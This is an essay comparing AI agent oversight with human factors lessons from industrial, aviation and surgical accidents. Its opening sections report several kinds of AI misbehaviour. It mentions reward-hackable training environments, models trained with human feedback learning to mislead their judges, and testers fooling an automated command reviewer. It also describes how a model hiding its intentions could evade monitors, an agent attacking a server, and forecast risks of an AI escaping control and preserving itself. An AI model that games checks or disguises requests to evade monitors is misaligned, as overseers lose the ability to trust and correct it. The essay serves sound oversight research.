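A better display does not necessarily make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping basket, and the user believed it, although the basket held two. The researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster,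 but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Anthropic's dismissed warnings

Developers' own staff make similar mistakes. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and a person then decided whether each flag was justified. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

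Overwork and vague criteria for dismissing flags are more likely explanations for this than the alert calculation. With problems in more than 10% of Anthropic's environments, the hypothetical monitor above would be right about nine times in ten, so ignoring it would be a poor strategy. Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria, but it doesn't report how often reviewers were wrong or describe their working conditions.

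Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control of training environments contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. If so, human review was one of the safeguards that failed. A human factors specialist might have measured how many flags a reviewer could judge properly in a day, though this might not have prevented the incidents.

### Where alignment researchers study people

Alignment researchers do run experiments on people, especially on how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about stories they had not read. In some trials, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In others, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% with a single adviser. The adviser resembles the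 faulty flight aid, and debate is a promising remedy for automation bias because it gives the judge a reason to doubt each side.

Alignment researchers have also found that a model trained on human judgements can learn which of its errors go unnoticed. Older human factors research rarely had to consider this problem, since a cockpit aid does not learn from the pilot's judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human judgements and then gave people a few minutes to assess the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

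These experiments measure how well a person and a machine perform together, as human factors researchers do, but they leave out most of the job of overseeing AI. The judge works for a short session, knows that each answer needs checking, and sees wrong answers often. An on-call engineer may see one real emergency in a year, at 3 a.m., while handling something else, so a method that works for the judge may fail for the engineer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that research on overseeing AI consists mostly of conceptual work and artificial checking tasks, with little on how people do it in real settings.

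Human factors researchers have instead applied their own field's methods to advanced AI. Paul Salmon, whose 2023 paper with nine colleagues urged their field to work on the subject, also worked with McLean and others on *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023). That paper analyses an imaginary system with human-level abilities that runs a road network. The researchers mapped the tasks in the network and the information that passes between them, then asked what would happen if each connection failed. They identified 363 risks, including the system escaping human control and trying to preserve itself, both of which alignment researchers would recognise. The method also covers failures among the people and organisations around the system, which experiments on judges leave out. But nobody can check the forecasts against a system that does not exist, and a list of 363 risks gives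 little guidance on which to address first.

Other researchers have borrowed ways of classifying human error. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point to HFACS, an aviation scheme that traces an accident from the pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. Their framework similarly treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. They divide an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, following Xing and colleagues (2017) rather than HFACS. For example, a coding agent makes an error of observation if it overlooks an existing part of a program and builds a duplicate.

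Ezell and colleagues do not claim that agents think like people, but their framework puts the agent in the pilot's place, which helps investigators ask what information it had and how it used it. The main categories cover the agent's training, software, surroundings and errors. They have no separate category for supervisors and managers, who are the focus of two of the four levels in HFACS. An investigator using these categories could explain why an agent attacked a server without asking why the on-call staff let the test continue, as OpenAI's did on 27 June.

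### What automated monitors leave to people

Software may soon make these worries obsolete by taking over the human role, much of which it has already taken over. In an illustrative count by Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which would once have interrupted the user. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. People review requests poorly after the fiftieth, so there is little reason to keep them approving routine commands.

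Software has trouble working out what the user wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, and only the user can settle whether they have. People also have to decide which systems an agent may trust and which actions the software should never approve. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* calls for higher-risk actions to stop for review, but people have to decide what counts as higher risk.

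People also have to check the monitor. Testers at OpenAI misled its automated reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is not a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. Bainbridge asked in 1983 who notices when the alarm system itself stops working properly. A second monitor can help, but somebody has to test that one too, and somebody has to decide whether to shut down a project or warn another company when the monitors disagree.

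Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the agent may have worked alone for hours, and the user has to make a difficult decision about work she has not followed. This is Bainbridge's takeover problem, although a company can usually pause an agent, unlike an aircraft. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Pausing the agent gives the user time to read what happened, provided the pause also stops any programs the agent has started elsewhere.

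Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. But a user who has let the classifier handle the last thousand decisions will be out of practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, might require the most spending on training. For an AI company, that could mean regular drills and practice alerts mixed in with the real ones. Airport software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers how many of these pictures the screeners miss.

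## Accidents and attacks where disciplines were kept apart

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet check who knew what before the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators of several accidents in older industries could check who knew what beforehand, because they read internal memos and questioned the people involved. Their inquiries are the best available evidence that keeping disciplines apart can cause harm, though each also found other causes.

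### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its feed water, which carries heat away, and the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through it for over two hours. An indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

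During the accident at Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically and supplied 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure, and they had learned never to let it fill up. A valve at the top of the tank had stuck open, so the level rose even as the reactor lost water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and overheated. In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on.

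The plant's engineers knew the equipment well but knew little about how people would use it in an emergency. Regulators and industry had concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could think of, the sudden break of a huge pipe, which machines have to handle because people have no time to act. A small leak develops slowly, and its outcome depends on the operators, but few people had studied what operators would do. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, told the inquiry that his colleagues had thought of the operator as "a force for good" who could only improve matters.

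A human factors specialist would have found much to change in the control room. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The alarm printer fell more than an hour behind and then jammed. According to the President's Commission, the firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. An operator also complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility did nothing.

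Risk analysts had useful knowledge too. A government study of reactor safety had shown in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could end just as badly. By 1979, American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years in total. If such accidents happen on average once in 400 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is

$$1-e^{-1}\approx 0.63 .$$

The commission concluded from the study's actual estimates that people should have expected an accident like this one. The NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed designs.

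The most specific warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, the pressuriser filled, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Recognising the stuck valve took about 25 minutes according to the NRC's record, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, and about 20 according to the commission. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and nothing serious followed.

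Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power might well uncover the core. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility gave similar warnings, but nobody passed them on to the plants. The commission called this a lack of "closure": people raised important safety issues and even studied them, but did not resolve them.

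In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, defends the men who made the same mistake 18 months later. Although he has a personal interest in the question, the commission largely agreed with him. It accepted that the operators' actions had turned an incident into an accident, but blamed their training, their written procedures, the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. It judged that these deficiencies made an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable".

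The separation was partly between disciplines, as in the control room, but the Davis-Besse warning failed because it didn't reach the operators, who worked for different companies from the engineers who understood the problem. Engineers at the manufacturer, the regulator and another utility already knew what operators might do wrong. A human factors specialist at Babcock & Wilcox could have written the same memo with no more success.

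The accident released little radiation. One projection was 0.7 extra cancers among the two million people living within 50 miles. The plant's owner lost the use of a reactor, and the commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

### Texas City

Refineries have two kinds of safety specialist. Some work on personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Others work on process safety, a branch of systems safety that aims to keep dangerous materials inside the pipes and tanks. BP's Texas City refinery had problems with both, but the company judged the refinery's safety mainly by the rate of personal injuries.

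On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with flammable liquid. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, the liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were in or near work trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum that released the liquid, according to the CSB.

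The CSB found that "most attention was focused on the injury rate" while the management of process safety had serious deficiencies, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007). It is easy to see why managers liked the injury rate. Suppose that one refinery has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 5% chance. Their chances of going ten years without one are

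$$0.99^{10}\approx 0.90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{10}\approx 0.60 .$$

A decade without an explosion is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the safer refinery, so it is weak evidence that you are running that one. Injuries happen often enough to compare every year, but preventing falls on stairs does not keep a tower from overfilling, so the injury rate can improve while the risk of an explosion grows.

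Process safety specialists would have looked at different evidence, and the refinery had a lot of it. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the CSB's final report, lists attempts since 1991 to remove drums of the kind that released the liquid, and earlier incidents in which towers had overfilled. A 2002 study had warned of a major accident, and one of the key risks recorded for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 people had died at the refinery. The CSB also found several problems familiar from Three Mile Island, including faulty instruments, a poor control-board display and operators without simulator training for dangerous situations. The operators were also tired, and there were too few of them.

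The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the regulator that might have corrected BP's reliance on injury rates, relied on them too. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and carried out one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Its head of enforcement replied that the agency had worked hard to direct its resources to where they were needed, CBS News reported.

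Separation only partly explains the accident. The CSB also blamed cost-cutting in the 1990s by Amoco, the previous owner, and then by BP. It found that warning signs had been visible for years and that company officials "did not intervene effectively". Some people with power over the budget had evidently heard what process safety specialists knew. The injury rate probably made the warnings easier to discount, but a company determined to save money might have discounted them anyway. The board titled its announcement *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

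### Triton

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that monitor conditions such as temperature and pressure and shut the plant down before they become dangerous. In 2017 an attacker gained remote access to a workstation connected to one plant's safety controllers and tried to reprogram them with malware that the security company FireEye named Triton. Some of the controllers went into a failed safe state and shut the plant down, which led the owner to investigate, according to CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017).

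The Triton attacker probably caused the shutdown by mistake. FireEye, quoted by Security Affairs, had "moderate confidence" that the attacker wanted the ability to cause physical damage. A technical analysis by samvartaka (2018) describes Triton as the first publicly known malware aimed at industrial safety controllers. CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, reported in its memo *New TRITON attack* (2019) that by April 2019 there were victims in North America as well as the Middle East.

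Safety engineers usually judge these controllers by how often they will fail when needed. Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure happens once in ten years and the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand. An accident should then happen about once in 10,000 years, provided the two events are independent. An attacker who can disable the controllers and also disturb the process can cause both at once, so the estimate no longer applies.

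A security engineer would have asked who could change the controllers' programs and from where. But security engineers also need their safety colleagues' knowledge of the process. Without it, they may not realise that a rarely used workstation matters far more than the email server.

Of the four cases, this one is the weakest evidence about separated disciplines. The public account comes mainly from security researchers who examined the malware, not from an official inquiry that questioned staff. There seems to be no published description of how the plant's safety and security teams divided their work. They may have worked closely together and still failed to stop a skilled attacker. The known loss was an interruption to production, and safety engineers deserve some credit for limiting it to that. They design controllers to fail safe because ordinary faults are inevitable, and this design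 apparently exposed an attack that most of them did not have in mind.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same type crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two flights died, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'*. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

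Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing's safety analysts had to judge how serious an unwanted activation of MCAS would be. That depends on the pilots:

$$\text{crash rate} = \text{fault rate}\times P(\text{crew does not recover}\mid\text{fault}).$$

In an invented example, a fault occurs once in a million flights. If one crew in a thousand fails to recover, there will be one crash in a billion flights. If half of them fail, there will be one in two million, 500 times as many, in the same aircraft. An analyst who is too optimistic about pilots will therefore rate the fault as less serious than it is, and the designers will not have to protect against it as thoroughly.

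Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. *Safety board*, by Koenig and Krisher, reports that Boeing still said after the crashes that the pilots should have been able to do so. Boeing's simulator tests with its test pilots had not included all the alerts that the fault would set off. Air101 (2019) reports that an official of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, said Boeing had not evaluated the "actual scenario" of the two crashes.

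The real crews faced a much more confusing situation. On the Ethiopian flight, a stall-warning device was shaking the captain's controls, and the captain's instruments disagreed with the first officer's, which were correct. The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot and failed, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Boeing's training manual recommended using automation to reduce workload when something goes wrong.

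In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB questioned the assumption about pilots and made seven recommendations. It wanted manufacturers to test how pilots respond to every alert and indication that a fault might produce. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had allowed such assumptions without clear direction on simultaneous alerts. Human factors specialists already knew that many alarms at once slow people down, and the commission on Three Mile Island had explained this at length 40 years earlier.

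A group that reviewed MCAS as a whole might still have discovered Boeing's assumption. The FAA asked experts from NASA and several countries' regulators to examine how it had approved the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted, as quoted by Reuters. The FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and they knew too little about the system, according to Engineering News' *Regulators' 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*. Anyone who received only part of the documentation would have found it hard to connect a sensor fault with what the pilots would see and hear.

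AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) explains that the panel also found Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its own employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. This bears on the question of cause, because a human factors specialist who asked for more simulator time would have been asking for money and delay, and might not have got either. The findings establish that an important claim about human behaviour went into the safety analysis without a realistic test, but not that Boeing lacked human factors specialists.

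### How the mechanisms compare

Each case shows one way a gap between disciplines can lead to a loss, and a different check might reveal each problem beforehand.

| Mechanism | Clearest case | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A warning does not reach the people who need it | Three Mile Island | Ask operators what they know about the last similar incident |
| A measure stands for the wrong hazard | Texas City | Ask whether the number would change if the worst accident became more likely |
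| A safeguard's designers leave out attackers | Triton | Ask who could alter the safeguard, and from where |
| An assumption about people goes untested | Boeing 737 MAX | Put ordinary crews in a simulator with every alarm the fault would cause |

An untested assumption should be the easiest to catch, because somebody has to write it into the safety analysis, where a reviewer can ask for evidence. A missing warning is much harder to catch, because people can't ask for information they don't know exists, as with the memo that the operators at Three Mile Island had never heard of. Everyone can see a misleading measure, but managers have little reason to question it because its results look good.

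Leaving out attackers differs from the other three omissions because publicizing the danger can increase it. Publicity about Davis-Besse could only have made other reactors safer, but publicity about a weakness in safety controllers helps attackers as well as defenders. Security engineers therefore sometimes have good reason to restrict a warning that safety engineers would want to broadcast.

The mechanisms also occur together, as they did at Three Mile Island. The valve light there was a small example of a misleading measure, since it tracked a signal instead of the valve itself, and the NRC's faith in operators was an untested assumption about people. More communication would have helped with the Davis-Besse memo. It would have helped less at Texas City, where warnings had circulated for years and the people who understood them needed more influence over spending.

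The AI incidents of 2026 resemble some of these cases more than others, though the resemblances do not establish what caused the incidents. The team at OpenAI that saw agents using a message board in May was in a similar position to the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, except that the people who needed to know worked for the same company. Anthropic's test instructions included an untested assumption that there was no internet access, which concerned a network rather than people. Like the designers of plant safety systems, the builders of many test environments had planned more for faults than for a determined opponent.

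### What inquiries cannot show

Investigators know which of many worries came true. The commission on Three Mile Island took more than 150 formal depositions and collected enough paper to fill about 300 feet of shelves. The CSB interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. A search on that scale will often find a memo that looks prophetic. Suppose that a company's engineers write 200 warnings a year, and that each has an independent 1% chance of resembling the next accident. The chance that at least one of them does is

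$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87 ,$$

even if the engineers have no special insight. A manager who reads all 200 beforehand cannot tell which one will matter, and an inquiry that quotes only that one makes the manager look more negligent than he was.

Some of the evidence that the accident at Three Mile Island was foreseeable is too specific to be explained by hindsight. The memo about Davis-Besse identified the mistake the operators would make and what it might do to the core, and the 1974 study estimated the likelihood of small leaks before the accident. This evidence supports expecting a serious small leak at some reactor in the country, but not necessarily at one with the faults of that control room, so it does not fully support the commission's claim that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". The commission itself pointed out that it had studied one accident at one plant, and it extended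 its conclusions to the rest of the industry only as far as the organisations it had examined were typical.

An inquiry's remit also affects which causes it finds. The NTSB stated that its report on the 737 MAX did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to other investigations. BP's explosion led to a separate review of the company's refineries by an outside panel, but that panel was not asked to find the explosion's root causes. Someone who reads only one report on an accident may assume that investigators left something out because it was unimportant, when it was outside their remit.

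Selection is a more serious problem, because nobody investigates the organisations that kept their disciplines apart and had no accident. Let $S$ stand for a company that keeps them apart and $A$ for an accident. Then

$$P(S\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(A)} .$$

If separating disciplines makes no difference to safety, the share of accidents at companies that separate them will match those companies' share of all companies. So if 90% of companies keep their disciplines apart, 90% of accidents will happen at such companies, and four accidents picked at random would all involve separated disciplines about 66% of the time. These four are also not a random sample, since writers on safety retell them because they illustrate this kind of failure.

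To measure the effect of keeping disciplines apart, researchers would need to compare accident rates at companies that combine them with rates at similar companies that don't. Major accidents are too rare for this in most industries, but near misses are more common. Davis-Besse had the same make of reactor as Three Mile Island, the same stuck valve and the same mistake by the operators, but it avoided a major accident because the reactor was at low power and someone closed a second valve in time. At Texas City, towers had been overfilled before the accident there. If companies recorded such events whether or not anyone was hurt, researchers could compare how often they happen at each company and how quickly staff recognise them.

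## What happened when other sectors joined disciplines

Surgery comes closest to letting researchers compare outcomes with and without methods from another discipline, because deaths after operations are common enough to measure. Major accidents are usually too rare for this. Many hospitals have adopted methods from human factors, mostly by way of aviation, and they did so at different times, so researchers can compare hospitals that had adopted them with those that had not. Airlines and nuclear plants changed more, but almost all of each industry changed, which left few unchanged airlines or plants for comparison.

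### Randomised trials in surgery

The World Health Organization (WHO) drew up its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon says what might go wrong, and the team checks that any antibiotics were given within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms the count of needles and sponges. Some items remind people of what they already know. Others are meant to get a nurse or junior doctor who notices a problem to mention it.

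Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues tested the checklist in Norway with a stepped-wedge trial, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Groups of surgical staff started using the checklist one after another in random order. Until the last group started, some groups were using it and others were not, so a general improvement in surgery would have shown up in both sets of groups.

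De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) give the trial's results in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies. In a sample of 5,295, complications followed 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In an Indian trial with 700 patients, by contrast, deaths fell from 10.0% to 5.7%, but the share of patients with complications did not fall significantly. If the two groups were equal in size, about 35 patients died without the checklist and 20 with it, a gap that chance alone would produce three or four times in a hundred.

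A French trial led by Duclos, *Cluster randomized trial to evaluate the impact of team training* (2016), tested whether team training adds any benefit once a hospital has the checklist. The researchers randomly assigned some of the operating teams from 31 hospitals to an aviation-based training programme. According to the review *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, deaths fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Training cut the odds of death by an estimated further 19%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 62% cut to a 72% increase, which is too wide to show whether the training works. Without the comparison group, the training would have appeared to succeed, because the death rate fell in the hospitals that received it.

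### Trained and untrained hospitals

The US Veterans Health Administration began a much larger programme in 2006. Each hospital closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. The course adapted crew resource management, which airlines had developed to get pilots to use the knowledge of everyone in the cockpit. Staff learned to challenge one another about risks and to follow a checklist in briefings before each operation and debriefings afterwards. Coaches then interviewed each hospital's team by telephone four times over the following year.

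In 2010, Neily, Mills and colleagues, in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that had not. They used records of 182,409 operations. Annual deaths fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. Training cannot explain the 7%, and whatever did explain it presumably affected the trained hospitals too. Dividing one change by the other removes this background trend:

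$$\frac{1-0.18}{1-0.07}=\frac{0.82}{0.93}\approx 0.88 .$$

The trained hospitals started at 17 deaths per 1,000 operations. The trend alone, a 7% fall, would have brought the rate to 15.8. The rate actually fell 18%, to 13.9, which is about 12% lower than the trend would have produced. By this estimate, training accounts for at most 1.9 of the 3.1 deaths avoided per 1,000 operations.

Even the 12% is uncertain. Combining the two published confidence intervals as if the groups were independent gives a range from a 25% reduction to a 4% increase. Neily and colleagues got a firmer result by comparing hospitals with similar starting points. The decline was about 50% greater with training (interval 10% to 107%). This figure compares two declines and does not mean that training halved deaths, although *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* gives the trained hospitals' reduction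 as "almost 50%".

The trained hospitals also had more room to improve, since they started at 17 deaths per 1,000 and the others at 15. Both groups ended at 14. Hospitals that have had a bad year tend to do better the next year whatever they do, and matching removes only part of this effect. Regional directors also ranked their preferred training dates partly by how ready their hospitals were, and a hospital that is ready for change may already be improving. But deaths fell by another 0.5 per 1,000 for each extra quarter a hospital spent in the programme, which is what we would expect if the training worked. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011), a companion analysis, also found fewer complications, but it used data from the same study.

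Staff described how briefings might save lives. In some briefings, they discovered that a patient was taking a blood thinner, or that a heart specialist had not yet cleared the patient for surgery. Someone already had this information or could have got it, and the briefing brought it to the surgeon in time.

Smaller British studies were less encouraging. *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome* (Morgan, Hadi and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of aviation-style training for staff in two operating theatres, with a third for comparison and observers at 72 operations. De Jager and colleagues list two controlled studies by Morgan's group, and complications did not fall with training in either. In one, the complication rate rose from 21.5% to 26.8% after a one-day course with follow-up coaching, while the comparison group's rate fell from 27.1% to 25.7%.

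Gains may also fade. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* describes a study by Forse and colleagues in which the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after team training but rose to 1.5% a year later. That study had no control group, so both changes could have had other causes.

### Eight cities and one province

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), the study that made the checklist famous, had no control group. It followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The hospitals ranged from a university centre in Seattle to a district hospital in Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks of its publication.

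Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, after the provincial government decided to publish how often each hospital used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations before adoption with 106,370 afterward, at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

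The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. A fall of 0.06 percentage points is about 64 fewer deaths in three months, and the confidence interval runs from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase. But the result rules out anything like the near-halving in the eight cities. The difference could have several explanations.

One possible explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the checklist's boxes without having the discussions it calls for. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, thought such figures unlikely. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where checklists were compulsory but staff fully completed only 39% of them. Deaths there fell only among patients with a complete checklist. But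 that comparison is misleading, because staff are most likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to die.

Training may also matter. Ontario did not require formal team training, and the other studies with large effects mostly combined the checklist with training or more extensive checks. Some of the people behind the eight-city study came to a similar view. Berry, Gawande, Haynes and colleagues designed a twelve-part programme for South Carolina on the premise that a checklist works only if teams change how they behave, as they describe in an abstract in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had run some kind of educational programme, so a complete lack of training can't explain the Ontario result.

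Ontario also had fewer deaths to prevent. Day surgery made up 61% of its operations, compared with about a tenth in the eight cities. In the eight-city study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the poorer sites and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the richer ones, though the second drop was not significant. De Jager and colleagues found no study from a developed country with a significant fall in deaths. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a Chilean study that did find fewer deaths, suggests that checklists may reveal which hospitals have not yet reached a high standard. The Norwegian trial is evidence against the idea that only poor hospitals benefit, at least for complications.

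The eight-city study may also have exaggerated the effect. People often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them, and journals are more likely to publish successes. At one hospital in a high-income country, 94% of patients received all six of the safety steps that Haynes and colleagues measured, both before and after the hospital introduced the checklist. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain the drop, but so could chance or staff knowing they were being studied.

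Ontario is probably the better guide to what a government can expect when it orders every hospital to use a checklist. But critics writing for Longwoods objected to the Ontario study's method and feared that its publication would harm patients. One of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals adopt the checklist. Randomised evidence is still scarce. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a later review of 13 studies, included no randomised trials.

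### Aviation

Airlines developed crew resource management after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had information that could have saved the aircraft. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew near Portland, Oregon, spent so long on a landing-gear fault that the aircraft ran out of fuel, although the flight engineer had warned that little was left. NASA held a workshop for airlines and researchers the next year, and United began training its crews in 1981. Pilots learn to state a concern plainly, divide up the work and invite correction, and they practise as a crew in a simulator.

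The psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training in 2001 and 28 more in 2006. Pilots generally liked it, and many learned from it and behaved differently in the simulator, but the reviewers could not establish that it prevented accidents. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 studies in a meta-analysis. They found large effects on attitudes and behaviour but had too little evidence to estimate an effect on accidents.

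Accidents are too rare to answer the question. Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a proportional reduction $r$ at the usual 5% significance level. The untrained group must then have about

$$m \approx \frac{7.84\,(2-r)}{r^2}$$

accidents. For a 20% reduction, $m$ is about 353. With one accident per million flights, each group would have to make some 353 million flights. Surgeons who lose 17 patients per 1,000 operations would need only about 21,000 operations in each group, and somewhat more in practice because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who helped to develop the training, and his colleagues accepted in 1999 that the accident rate would never give a firm answer.

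Flying has become much safer since United Airlines introduced crew resource management training in 1981, but engines, simulators and collision warnings have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed. One case suggests that it helped. In 1989 a United aircraft lost all its hydraulic controls and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain gave the training much of the credit, though nobody knows how an untrained crew would have done.

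### Nuclear power

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO staff and engineers from other plants visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and rate the plant from 1 to 5. INPO shares the ratings privately with the utilities' chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO also collects reports of faults and sends warnings to every plant, whereas nobody had sent every plant the warning in the memo about Davis-Besse.

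At the same time, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, required utilities to review their control rooms against human factors principles, have an adviser with engineering training available on every shift, and rewrite their emergency procedures. Under the new procedures, operators respond to symptoms such as falling pressure without first having to identify the accident.

In 2010 INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. Plants' output had risen from 63% of their maximum to more than 91%, and workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

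It is much harder to say what caused the decline. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no untrained group for comparison, and INPO's inspections, the NRC's rules and decades of experience all came during the same period. Owners also closed some troubled plants. If three plants out of ten shut down automatically 14 times a year and the other seven do so four times, the average is seven, and closing the worst three reduces it to four without any plant improving. Closures could explain part of a fall to zero, but not all of it.

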